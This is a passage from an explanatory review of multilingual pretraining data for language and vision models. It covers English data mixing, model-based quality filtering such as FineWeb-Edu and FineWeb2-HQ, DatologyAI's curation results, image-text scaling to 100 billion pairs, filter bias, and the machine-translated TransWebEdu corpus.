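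With German as the target, ordinary English web text raised the model to the level of one trained on 5 billion German tokens, and FineWeb-Edu, an English dataset filtered for educational content, raised it to the level of one trained on 10 billion. These gains are much larger than those for Arabic. German is closer to English, but the tests were again translated from English, which Seto and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

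Adding English text made up for the shortage only at some model sizes. With 250 million German tokens, doubling the model to 2.7 billion parameters barely improved it. The larger model needed at least a billion German tokens to benefit much, and about 40 of the languages in mC4 have fewer than that.

The better English dataset helped German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, but not Chinese, Japanese or Korean. For Japanese, adding Chinese worked better than adding FineWeb-Edu, even though there was less Chinese text, it hadn't gone through the same educational filter, and the test questions came from English. The script Chinese partly shares with Japanese probably helped, as in ATLAS.

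This result comes from one pair of languages, but it agrees with Foroutan and colleagues' finding that Russian can replace English for smaller languages written in Cyrillic. Other languages also have plenty of text to try. The largest Arabic mixture used less than 90 billion English tokens, and FineWeb2 has about a trillion Russian tokens. If new text in any language can prevent overfitting, Russian or Chinese should provide that part of the benefit for Arabic or Swahili. The gain in factual knowledge might be harder to replace, because it depends on what people have written about in each language and on what the tests cover.

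The Arabic and Swahili experiments added only English, so English's lead partly reflects what researchers chose to test. The German, Arabic and Swahili studies all come from Apple, and Skyler Seto and Natalie Schluter worked on all three. The results do show that a model of useful size for a small language has to get most of its training text from other languages. Researchers could test whether that text must be English by repeating the Arabic runs with Russian, Chinese or Hebrew and evaluating the models on questions originally written in Arabic.

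## FineWeb2-HQ and a 20-trillion-token corpus: training on fewer, better pages

Besides repeating text or mixing in English to stretch a small corpus, a builder can discard the worse pages to try to get more out of each token. This matters for the second step of Held and colleagues' argument, because if a model learns as much from a tenth of the text, its builder has less reason to use all the web text available.

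FineWeb2 filters pages with simple rules, which can't separate a clear explanation of photosynthesis from a fluent hotel advertisement. Model-based filtering is meant to make that distinction, using a small classifier trained to assess a page's content.

### How a quality filter works

The best-known English example is FineWeb-Edu. A Hugging Face team built it from FineWeb in four steps, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024).

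1. **Choose example pages.** The team had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Its instructions asked for grade-school and middle-school knowledge, to stop the model from favouring research abstracts.
2. **Train a classifier.** Running a 70-billion-parameter model over the whole dataset would take far too much compute, so the team trained a much smaller one to imitate the scores. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a simple formula turns those numbers into a score.
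3. **Score the crawl.** This took 6,000 hours of graphics-processor time for all 15 trillion tokens.
4. **Keep the top share.** The team kept pages that scored 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, under 9 percent of the original.

The researchers then trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent on MMLU, compared with 33 percent for the one trained on FineWeb. On the ARC science questions, the two scored 57 and 46 percent, respectively.

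The examples in the first step determine what counts as quality. In FineWeb-Edu, quality mostly means similarity to a textbook. It has relatively more pages about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and fewer about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it were better at predicting Wikipedia and research papers, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

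### Filters for Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish

In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), of the Swiss university EPFL, built filters of this kind for other languages. They used existing collections of questions and answers as good examples, rather than having a model score pages. These included exam questions, chatbot conversations and the Aya Collection, a large set of instructions and responses in 101 languages. For bad examples they took random pages from FineWeb2, assuming that most web pages aren't especially informative. They trained a separate classifier for each language, on up to 80,000 good and 80,000 bad examples.

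The FineWeb2-HQ paper compares two main kinds of classifier. FastText works from words and short sequences of words, and runs quickly on ordinary processors. The other kind uses XLM-R to turn the first 512 tokens of a page into 768 numbers, which a small neural network converts into a score. The XLM-R classifiers selected better training text overall, but FastText was still worth using where computing power is limited.

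To test the filters, the researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models, each on a single language. In Chinese, German and French, they kept the top 10 percent of pages. Models trained on those pages needed as little as 15 percent of the tokens to match the MMLU scores of models trained on ordinary FineWeb2 text. Arabic and Danish have less text, so the researchers kept 56 percent of the Arabic pages and 65 percent of the Danish pages, and the gains were smaller.

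The scores behind the 15 percent figure are very low. After 119 billion tokens, the French model trained on unfiltered text scored 27.1 percent on MMLU and the one trained on filtered text scored 29.0, while guessing would score 25. Matching the unfiltered model, which is only two points better than guessing, is a weak test of how much text a useful model needs. The Chinese result is more convincing because accuracy rose from 30.1 to 33.1 percent on exam questions written in Chinese.

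The filter might also have selected pages containing the test questions, because translated MMLU questions were among the examples of good text it was given. Messmer and colleagues checked this by removing every training page that shared 13 consecutive words with one of the tests, and the French MMLU score barely changed. A filter that used only the Aya Collection as its good examples also did nearly as well as the full version. One that used only a collection of local exams did worse than no filter at all, possibly because the collection is small and its German part is mostly driving-test questions.

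The 15 percent refers only to the tokens the model trains on, and builders still have to collect the pages that the filter discards. A filter that keeps a tenth of the pages needs ten crawled tokens for each one it keeps, just as FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens were selected from a 15-trillion-token dataset. Filtering therefore saves compute but gives builders no reason to collect less of the web. If anything, it gives them a reason to collect more, because a larger crawl lets them filter more strictly.

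Filtering is also a much worse trade for a language with little text. If training on 15 filtered tokens works as well as training on 100 ordinary ones, each filtered token is worth about 6.7 ordinary tokens. Keeping a tenth of FineWeb2's 25 billion Hindi tokens leaves 2.5 billion, worth about 17 billion ordinary tokens, which is less than the builder started with. A filter this strict helps a builder who is short of text only if each remaining token is worth more than ten ordinary ones. The Apple researchers' English test, in which the top 1 percent of pages did worse than the next 9 percent, also suggests that filtering can be too strict.

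The resulting dataset, FineWeb2-HQ, covers 20 languages and keeps 10 percent of the pages in each. None of the 20 is a major language of South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch make up 44 percent of its documents, up from 37 percent in FineWeb2, partly because it leaves out the smaller languages. Keeping the same percentage of pages in every language can't correct an imbalance between them.

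### Borrowing a filter from another language

Many languages are short of both text and examples of good pages for training a filter. Even for Danish, Messmer and colleagues had too few examples to train one version of their filter. Later researchers have tried training filters on languages with plenty of examples and applying them to other languages.

A quality filter can work on a language it wasn't trained on because multilingual embedding models give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, whatever the language. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, then used it to filter French. A model trained on the selected pages averaged 41.5 percent across eight tests, compared with 40.9 for a French-trained filter and 39.5 for unfiltered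 text. Changing the random seed moved the French average by 0.8 points, so the Nordic filter was about as good as the French one and probably no better. The researchers can't tell whether it selects informative writing or just the layout of encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer pages.

The same study tested strict filtering in Arabic. Keeping 10 percent of the pages and repeating them ten times gave an average score of 37.0, while keeping 56 percent gave 37.6. The gap is small, about twice the variation between seeds, but it is consistent with the calculation for Hindi. Even in French, which has far more text, keeping 15 percent worked better than keeping 10.

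In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Ali, Brack and colleagues had fifteen annotators rate 511 English pages for educational value, and machine-translated the pages into 35 European languages. They used the ratings to find the three language models whose rankings came closest to the human ones. These models scored up to 500,000 web pages in each language, and the researchers trained small classifiers on the scores.

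They applied the classifiers to FineWeb2's raw text, before its rules had removed any pages. The looser of two settings kept 4.8 percent more tokens than FineWeb2's rules do, and models trained on the result scored 4.6 percent higher. The stricter setting kept 15.8 percent fewer tokens and raised scores by 7.2 percent. The rules had been discarding useful pages, so a better filter can give a small language more and better text. The classifiers also worked on Arabic, Thai and Chinese without further training. They were least accurate on Irish, Maltese and Basque, so they may also be less accurate on other languages that embedding models have seen little of.

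*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) has the widest coverage so far. The researchers machine-translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's. They then trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. With 1-billion-parameter models, filtering raised the average test score from 38.5 to 41.4 percent. With 8-billion-parameter models, the best version gained only about half a point, and the filtered models did no worse on tests of regional knowledge. But the larger models had already been trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, and only the last 63 billion were filtered, so this is weak evidence about the effect of filtering from the start.

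These methods also take their standard of a good page from English. The people in Ali and colleagues' study rated English pages, and Sabolčec and colleagues' classifier was trained to predict how an English classifier would rate a translation. A page in Thai about a Thai subject may still have to resemble an American school text to be kept. The reported scores don't measure how many good pages are discarded because they don't resemble one.

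In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) selected pages without training a classifier. They combined the public web datasets for Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, removed duplicates, and marked the pages that had appeared in at least two of the datasets. They reasoned that a page that passed several teams' filters is probably good. For Arabic, a model trained only on these pages scored 4.5 percent higher than one trained on the best single dataset.

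Their count of the combined text matters more here than the filter:

| Language | FineWeb2 alone (billion tokens) | Public datasets combined, without duplicates | Pages found in two or more datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 64 | 178 | 54 |
| Hindi | 25 | 76 | 27 |

Both studies behind these counts used Llama 3.2's tokenizer. Combining datasets triples the Hindi text, so part of the Hindi shortage came from relying on a single dataset. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Arabic now has enough text to meet the 20-to-1 rule without repetition. Hindi needs only a little over two passes by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, down from between seven and eight. Most of the added text still comes from web crawls, but it is in Hindi, and the builder only needs to download and deduplicate it.

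### DatologyAI's experiments in 13 languages

The largest claims for filtering come from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* covers Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian and Vietnamese. For each one, the company trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in the other language. It compared three versions:

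- neither half curated
- only the English half curated
- both halves curated

Curating only the English half of the data raised scores in the other language by 3.9 percent on average. Of the 13 languages, only Bengali didn't gain. Curating both halves raised scores in the other language by 16.9 percent. These gains are relative, so a score of 40 would rise to 41.6 with a 3.9 percent gain and to 46.8 with a 16.9 percent gain. Curating the other language also raised English scores by 1.2 percent.

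Better English text helped Western European languages most, with a gain of 8.6 percent for languages such as Spanish, French and German, compared with 3.9 percent for languages such as Hindi and Arabic. If those are plain averages over the five languages named, the remaining eight gained only about 2 percent. Improving only the English text, which is the easiest to improve, would widen the gap between European languages and most of the others.

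The baseline text, which the company calls "uncurated", came from FineWeb2 and DCLM, an English dataset whose builders had already selected pages with a classifier. That makes the gain from English more impressive, since the company improved on text that was already good. The 16.9 percent gain is harder to interpret. FineWeb2 was filtered only with rules, and the company didn't compare its work with FineWeb2-HQ, so an ordinary public filter might have produced much of the same gain. The company also had language models rewrite pages, so the result doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because the company describes its methods only in outline.

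### The trillion-token models

DatologyAI then built a general dataset of 20 trillion tokens and trained two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on a random trillion of them. The multilingual share rose during training:

| Phase | Tokens | Multilingual share | Multilingual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 billion | 5% | 32.5 billion |
| 2 | 250 billion | 10% | 25 billion |
| 3 | 100 billion | 20% | 20 billion |
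| Total | 1 trillion | 7.75% | 77.5 billion |

That is about 6 billion tokens per language. The company reports that the models match or beat strong public models with 4 to 10 times less training compute. The scores below average the company's results on MMLU, ARC and Belebele, a reading test with the same passages in every language. Random guessing would score about 25.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²² operations) | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali |
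|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 3B | 3 billion | 1.8 | 57 | 39 | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 16 | 53 | 39 | 34 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 19 | 60 | 43 | 29 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 3 billion | 27 | 66 | 45 | 43 |
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 4.8 | 68 | 49 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 72 | 65 | 47 | 44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 170 | 82 | 68 | 68 |
| Sarvam-1 | 2 billion | 4.8 | not reported | 53 | 51 |

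The company's main examples of saved compute all compare one of its models with a smaller one. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat SmolLM3 and IBM's Granite, which have 3 billion, and its 3-billion-parameter model beat LFM2.5, which has 1.2 billion. But the smaller models' developers had deliberately overtrained them, on 11 to 28 trillion tokens. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.08 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, 2.10 for SmolLM3 and 2.09 for Granite. It predicts 2.15 for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens and 2.18 for LFM2.5. The larger model should therefore win each comparison even without curation. The formula is unreliable this far outside the range of the original runs, but the examples are still weak evidence about data quality.

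Another reason LFM2.5 is a poor comparison is that it evidently can't use Hindi, Vietnamese or Indonesian, where its scores are close to chance. But in Spanish it averaged 57, the same as DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model.

Comparisons between models of the same size are more useful, and they give mixed results. DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model slightly beat Llama 3.1 8B in all three languages with a fifteenth of the compute, and its 3-billion-parameter model did at least as well as Llama 3.2 3B with about a ninth. But Granite was well ahead of DatologyAI's smaller model and Qwen3 8B was far ahead of the larger one, though both used much more compute. Curation seems to let a builder reach the level of Meta's 2024 models with far less text, but it doesn't produce a model that competes with the best of its size.

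DatologyAI estimates that Meta used about 100 billion tokens for each supported language in Llama 3.2. DatologyAI's own 3-billion-parameter model reached the same Hindi score with around 6 billion Hindi tokens, about a quarter of the Hindi text in FineWeb2, so enough Hindi text already exists to reach that score.

However, DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model scored 19 points higher in Spanish than in Hindi, despite training on equal amounts of curated text in each language. Llama 3.1 8B had the same 19-point gap. The gap may come partly from the tests, since the Hindi and Spanish versions have different translators, and partly from Hindi words using more tokens.

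The Indian company Sarvam AI took the opposite approach with Sarvam-1, a 2-billion-parameter model trained mainly for Indian languages. DatologyAI estimates that it was trained on 200 billion tokens of Hindi and 100 billion of Bengali. Sarvam-1 used the same training compute as DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model but scored 4 points higher in Hindi and 6 points higher in Bengali. For a developer who needs only those languages, training on a large amount of text in them worked better than training on a small, carefully chosen amount alongside English. DatologyAI points out that Sarvam-1 is much weaker in other languages.

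### Bad data or too few parameters

*Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* also claims that the curse of multilinguality, in which models get worse as builders add languages, arises mainly because the added text is lower quality. DatologyAI argues that noisy pages in one language interfere with what the model learns in the others, whereas ATLAS attributes the curse to languages competing for a limited number of parameters. If DatologyAI is right, builders could cover more languages by cleaning the text, without enlarging the model.

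The experiments support part of this claim. Improving the text in one language usually helped the other, which wouldn't happen if the languages only competed for space. But every model in the controlled tests was trained on exactly two languages. To test the claim, the company would need to vary the number of languages, with both curated and uncurated text, and see whether curation reduces the rise in loss as languages are added. It would also need models trained on only one language, to measure how much adding a second raises loss.

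Messmer and colleagues came closer to that test. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on their five languages, with 119 billion tokens of each, and compared it with five single-language models, each trained on the same amount of its own language. In French, the shared model was slightly worse than the single-language model when both were trained on unfiltered text, but slightly better when both were trained on filtered text. The same reversal occurred in every other language except Chinese. The differences are small, though, each comparison rests on a single run, and the experiment covered only five languages.

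Capacity clearly matters too. Dag and colleagues found that adding languages did far less harm to models with 32 experts than to ordinary ones. Both were trained on the same text, so bad data can't explain the difference. It seems most likely that noisy text makes the curse worse and that cleaning it delays the need for a bigger model. The length of that delay is unknown because nobody has added a measure of data quality to a formula like ATLAS's.

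### Where the better pages come from

Better selection reduces the amount of text a model needs for training, but all of DatologyAI's original text still comes from the usual public datasets built on web crawls, including FineWeb and FineWeb2. The best Spanish pages in Common Crawl are still a sample of the Spanish-language web, with whatever mix of countries the archive happened to have.

The mixture is also less multilingual than those of its competitors. About 92 percent of the trillion tokens were English text, code, and scientific and technical material. The company presents the small multilingual share as an advantage, because a builder can add 13 languages without giving up much else. Held and colleagues would see it as the problem, because the model learns most of what it knows from English and gets just enough Hindi to answer in it.

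Better data did not shorten training runs at the largest scale either. The American company Arcee AI trained Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, on 17 trillion tokens from DatologyAI's dataset. Multilingual text again made up 7.75 percent, leaving nearly 16 trillion tokens of other data. A developer with a fixed budget can use the savings from curation to train a better model, and large developers have a strong incentive to do so.

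The dataset is also not a counterexample to the strong reading, which holds that a competitive multilingual model needs nearly all the available web text. Language models generated more than 8 trillion of its 20 trillion tokens, so it depends indirectly on the text those models were trained on. The published compute figures leave out the compute used to generate those tokens, though builders who reuse the dataset can spread that compute over many training runs.

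The tests favour English sources too. DatologyAI used translations of MMLU, which began as American exam questions, and ARC, which began as American school science questions. As with the Arabic science questions, facts learned from English help on such tests, so a model could gain 16.9 percent without knowing any more about India.

The company didn't test whether good pages can replace Western text or only reduce how much text of every kind a builder needs. Evidence that they can replace it would weaken the critics' argument most. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the company's 77.5 billion multilingual tokens are enough for a model of nearly 4 billion parameters. Training one on those tokens alone, or with Russian and Chinese in place of the English, would answer the question.

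## One hundred billion image-text pairs: what more data adds and filtering removes

The largest experiment on whether more data teaches a model about places that rarely appear on the web used images paired with captions. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models at Google DeepMind on 1, 10 and 100 billion of these pairs from web pages. The largest earlier datasets of this kind had around 10 billion.

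The models turn each image and caption into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists for matching pairs closer together and those for mismatched pairs farther apart. A trained model can label a new photo by picking the label whose list is closest to the photo's.

### The same mix at three sizes

The two smaller datasets are random samples of the largest, so all three have the same mix of languages and countries. About 35 percent of the pairs come from English pages and 0.8 percent from pages in seven languages that the researchers class as low-resource: Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu. The researchers removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by quality or language.

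Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total. Models trained on the smallest dataset processed each pair 100 times, while those trained on the largest processed each pair once. Since compute and the Western share of the data stayed the same, any difference in results comes from the variety of the data.

The researchers trained models of three sizes. These are the average error rates of the largest, which has about 600 million parameters:

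| Tests | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western-centric | 27.3% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Cultural diversity | 46.7% | 41.8% | 39.5% |
| Low-resource languages | 86.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Other languages | 53.4% | 43.1% | 41.8% |

Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs did not measurably change scores on the Western-centric tests, but it raised scores on the cultural tests by more than two points. The middle-sized model also gained more on the cultural tests (2.7 points) than on the Western-centric ones (0.7). The label "Western-centric" is loose, because the group includes ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, but also slides of bowel tissue and close-ups of textures, which have no obvious link to any culture.

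The cultural average combines two kinds of test. In three tests, the model names a household object or a landmark in photos from many countries. In the other three, it guesses where a photo was taken after seeing ten examples from each place. The extra data helped the largest model mostly on the location tests, where its error fell by an average of 3.7 points, compared with 0.9 points on the naming tests.

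### Why rare subjects need large samples

Suppose one web image in 100 million shows a particular regional festival. The three datasets then contain about 10, 100 and 1,000 photos of it. Each model trains on festival photos about 1,000 times, but the first repeats the same ten photos about 100 times each, while the third gets 1,000 different ones. The smaller datasets already contain many different photos of a common subject such as dogs, so more of them add little.

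Telugu follows this pattern. It accounts for 0.036 percent of the pages, or roughly 360,000, 3.6 million and 36 million pairs in the three datasets. The largest model matched photos to the right Telugu caption 3.6, 26.9 and 34.7 percent of the time after training on each dataset in turn. Maori, at 0.001 percent, has about a million pairs even in the largest dataset, and the model's score for it stayed at around 1 percent.

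More data did not reduce the measured gender bias. The largest model matched random images with "male" rather than "female" 85 percent of the time when trained on 10 billion pairs and 87 percent when trained on 100 billion. The accuracy gap between photos from the richest and poorest households also barely changed. A larger sample can add missing subjects, but it presumably repeats associations common across the web.

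A smaller random sample has the same Western share and leaves out more of the rare subjects, so volume alone does not make a model Western. Curators using the data-efficient methods that Held and colleagues hope for would have to look for those subjects deliberately. The result gives builders another reason to collect all the web data they can.

### Changing the mix instead

Wang and colleagues also tried raising each of the seven low-resource languages to 1 percent of the training data. These are the error rates for the middle-sized model:

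| Dataset | Low-resource languages | Cultural diversity | Western-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion pairs, original mix | 77.1% | 46.7% | 27.6% |
| 10 billion pairs, rebalanced | 72.0% | 47.1% | 28.5% |
| 100 billion pairs, original mix | 75.0% | 44.0% | 26.9% |
| 100 billion pairs, rebalanced | 70.1% | 43.3% | 27.6% |

For the seven languages, rebalancing helped more than collecting ten times as much data, even though with 10 billion pairs the model would have trained on the Telugu examples nearly 280 times. On the cultural tests, rebalancing the smaller dataset didn't help at all, but using the larger dataset did. Adding Telugu captions does little for photos from Peru or Ghana, so a builder who wants to cover more places can't rely on adjusting language shares alone.

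### What image filters remove

Builders of image datasets often use CLIP, an earlier model from OpenAI, to discard pairs whose caption doesn't seem to fit the image. Wang and colleagues compared a random sample of 5 billion English pairs with 5 billion that CLIP had selected and 5 billion selected by a second filter, which they had trained on multilingual web data. The error rates below are for middle-sized models after 30 billion training examples:

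| Filter | Western-centric | Cultural diversity | Landmarks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 49.5% | 44.2% |
| CLIP | 22.1% | 55.0% | 46.4% |
| Second filter | 23.4% | 61.8% | 70.2% |

Filtering with CLIP lowered the error by about one point on the Western-centric tests but raised it by more than five on the cultural ones, probably because a filter gives a correct caption a low score if it doesn't recognise the subject. Training the filter on multilingual data didn't prevent this, and the second filter did even more damage. But the second filter improved the naming of household objects, so filtering doesn't harm results on every cultural test.

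A simpler filter keeps only images with English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested it by training small models on 10 billion examples each. (Three of the researchers also worked on the 100-billion-pair experiment.) In one version of the data, they kept captions in every language but machine-translated them into English. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better:

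| Training data | ImageNet | Landmarks | Guessing a photo's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 70.4% | 43.8% | 23.2% |
| All languages | 66.8% | 46.2% | 37.1% |
| All languages, translated into English | 68.2% | 49.5% | 36.5% |

The English-only model labeled Tehran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Toronto, while the model trained on all languages labeled it correctly. Using the translated captions also cut the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households from 32.5 to 27.4 points. Since every caption in that version is in English, its better performance on the rest of the world must come largely from the images and what their captions describe.

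Builders can get some of this benefit without giving up much on the standard tests. A model trained on five parts English-only data to one part translated global data scored 46.4 percent on landmarks and 70.3 percent on ImageNet. The ImageNet score is almost the same as with English alone, so builders who judge their data only by ImageNet would have no reason to try the mix.

Pouget and colleagues also found that a multilingual test can fail to measure local knowledge. On the photo collection that the 100-billion-pair experiment later used for its language tests, the English-only and global models scored about the same with English captions. Most of the collection's photos from outside the West look as if tourists took them, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars. The gains in Telugu and Bengali are therefore evidence that a model has learned the languages, but not that it knows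 more about the places where people speak them.

### Whose writing text filters keep

A text filter's effects depend on whose writing its builder chose as examples of quality. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and articles popular on Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

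Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, and the measured factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food.

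The filter's scores had little to do with other ideas of quality. It rated articles from unreliable news sites as highly as those from reliable ones. For essays from an English-language exam, the score depended far more on the exam question than on the essay's grade, and essays about advertising scored highest. More recent filters may have a similar weakness. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that classifiers like FineWeb-Edu's can reward a Wikipedia-like style.

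The school newspapers are all American, so they can't show how filters treat writing from other countries. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites to find out who ran them and where. It then tested six quality filters and four language classifiers on other pages from the same sites.

A common set of filtering rules, from DeepMind's Gopher, removed 31 percent of pages from East Asia and 30 percent from South Asia, compared with 26 percent from northern Europe. Central Asia also lost only 26 percent, so the rules didn't remove more pages from every non-Western region. Language classifiers could produce larger differences. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed another test for English.

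Part of the reason is that many East Asian sites in the sample sell industrial products, and their pages are largely specifications. Others mix English with another language, or contain names that the classifiers don't recognise as English. All four language classifiers still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and length. For the quality filters, topic usually mattered more than region, and a country's scores had no significant relationship with its economic output.

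Filters for harmful content can also remove text about particular groups. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four of these filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, including the "bad words" list that Bender and colleagues had criticised. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list caught 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people, 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people and 99 percent of those mentioning Central Americans. These rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show how much of each group's text the list would remove overall. Two annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged sentences they read.

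Filtering sometimes affects Western groups most. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared how often filters removed mentions of men and women from Western and formerly colonised countries, and mentions of Western women had the highest removal rate in four of five cases.

### From images to text

More data should also help text models learn about rare subjects, since a small sample will probably miss a fact that appears on one page in 100 million. But the size of the benefit may be quite different, because a photo of a kitchen contains clues about its location even if the caption is just "kitchen", while a text model learns only what somebody wrote down. The location tests, which produced most of the cultural gains, have no close equivalent in text.

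The gains also did not clearly carry over to a model that generates text. Wang and colleagues connected their middle-sized image models to PaliGemma, Google's system for captioning images and answering questions about them. The average score was 75.1 with the image model trained on 1 billion pairs, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion. Few of the tasks tested knowledge of particular places, so these scores are weak evidence against a cultural benefit.

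Existing text experiments don't settle the question either. Muennighoff and colleagues compared new text with repeated text, but only in English and without testing local knowledge. Held, Hall and colleagues found that adding text alone left the gaps between national varieties of English unchanged. In the image experiment, by contrast, the gap between low-resource and other languages narrowed from 30.6 to 29.1 points when the dataset grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs.

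Supply is a more basic obstacle. Results in Telugu improved because the web had another 32 million Telugu image-text pairs to add. A developer who already uses all the Swahili text in the public datasets can't take a sample ten times as large. Larger crawls could still add English pages about East Africa, but these would improve the model's knowledge of the region without adding much Swahili to its training data.

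The best evidence on filtering multilingual text is more encouraging than the image results. Sabolčec and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on English and the 20 largest other languages in FineWeb2. On INCLUDE, a benchmark of regional knowledge, the model trained on unfiltered text scored 28.2 percent, and four models trained on only the top 10 percent of pages scored between 28.7 and 29.6 percent. But guessing would score about 25 percent, so models this small may have learned too little about any region for a loss to show.

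Their 8-billion-parameter models showed a clearer difference on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge. Models scored 61.6 percent when the filter for their training data had been trained on about 100 languages, and 59.3 percent when it had been trained only on English. The researchers did not run this test on a model trained on unfiltered data, so the effect of filtering itself is unknown.

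Keeping the same share of pages in every language may also be a mistake. *propella-1* (2026) found that how commercial and informative FineWeb2's pages are differs considerably across six European languages. A cut-off that works for German could discard too many Finnish pages. The differences may be larger for languages outside Europe, which the comparison did not include.

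## TransWebEdu: translating English text into other languages

Sampling and filtering can only select from pages that people have already written in a language. Machine translation can add more, and English has plenty of good pages to translate. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on English educational pages and their translations into nine languages.

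### Making the corpus

TransWebEdu combines a random sample of FineWeb-Edu, an English dataset of educational pages, with translations of that sample into Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. The English sample has about 115 billion tokens, and the full dataset has 1.7 trillion.

TransWebEdu deliberately used a small translator, NLLB-200-1.3B from Meta's 200-language translation project, to find out whether rough translations would be good enough. It split each page into sentences, translated each one separately, and joined the results. This loses context. In French, for example, "it" becomes *il* or *elle* depending on a noun that may be in the previous sentence.

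They report that translating into each language took at most 168 hours on a single Nvidia GH200 chip. That is almost 200,000 tokens a second, which seems optimistic. But even if it took ten times as long, translating into all nine languages would have taken less than twice the 8,366 chip-hours they spent training the model.

An earlier version used a translator that required more compute. In *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model, translate 63 billion tokens into French, German and Spanish. They estimate that this took 6 × 10²² operations, 15 times the compute used to train their model on the result. The usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token gives only a tenth of that, but even the lower figure exceeds the training compute. The extra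 compute brought no measurable benefit. When the team later retrained on NLLB's translations of the same pages, the model averaged 47.2 percent across the four languages, compared with 46.7 percent for Mistral's translations.

TransWebEdu has 184 billion tokens of Swahili, more than 200 times as many as MADLAD-400, though the two counts come from different tokenizers. Measured in tokens, translation ends the shortage of Swahili text, but all ten languages share the same set of about 97 million pages, so training on the whole dataset repeats the same content in ten languages.

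### Scores on the standard tests

The resulting model, TransWebLLM, has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, a little less than one pass. Wang and colleagues compared it with public models on tests of science, common sense and reading. The last column averages the nine languages other than English:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | French | Arabic | Indonesian | Swahili | Welsh | Average |
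|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 1.3 billion | 1.5 trillion | 46.1 | 39.3 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 38.7 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 44.1 | 34.8 | 44.7 | 38.3 | 31.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 48.7 | 37.4 | 46.2 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| Gemma | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 37.3 | 48.3 | 40.2 | 32.3 | 43.8 |

In the preprint, TransWebLLM beat Llama 3.2 with a sixth of the training tokens and matched a Gemma model twice its size. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues compare TransWebLLM with Gemma 3 and reach a similar conclusion.

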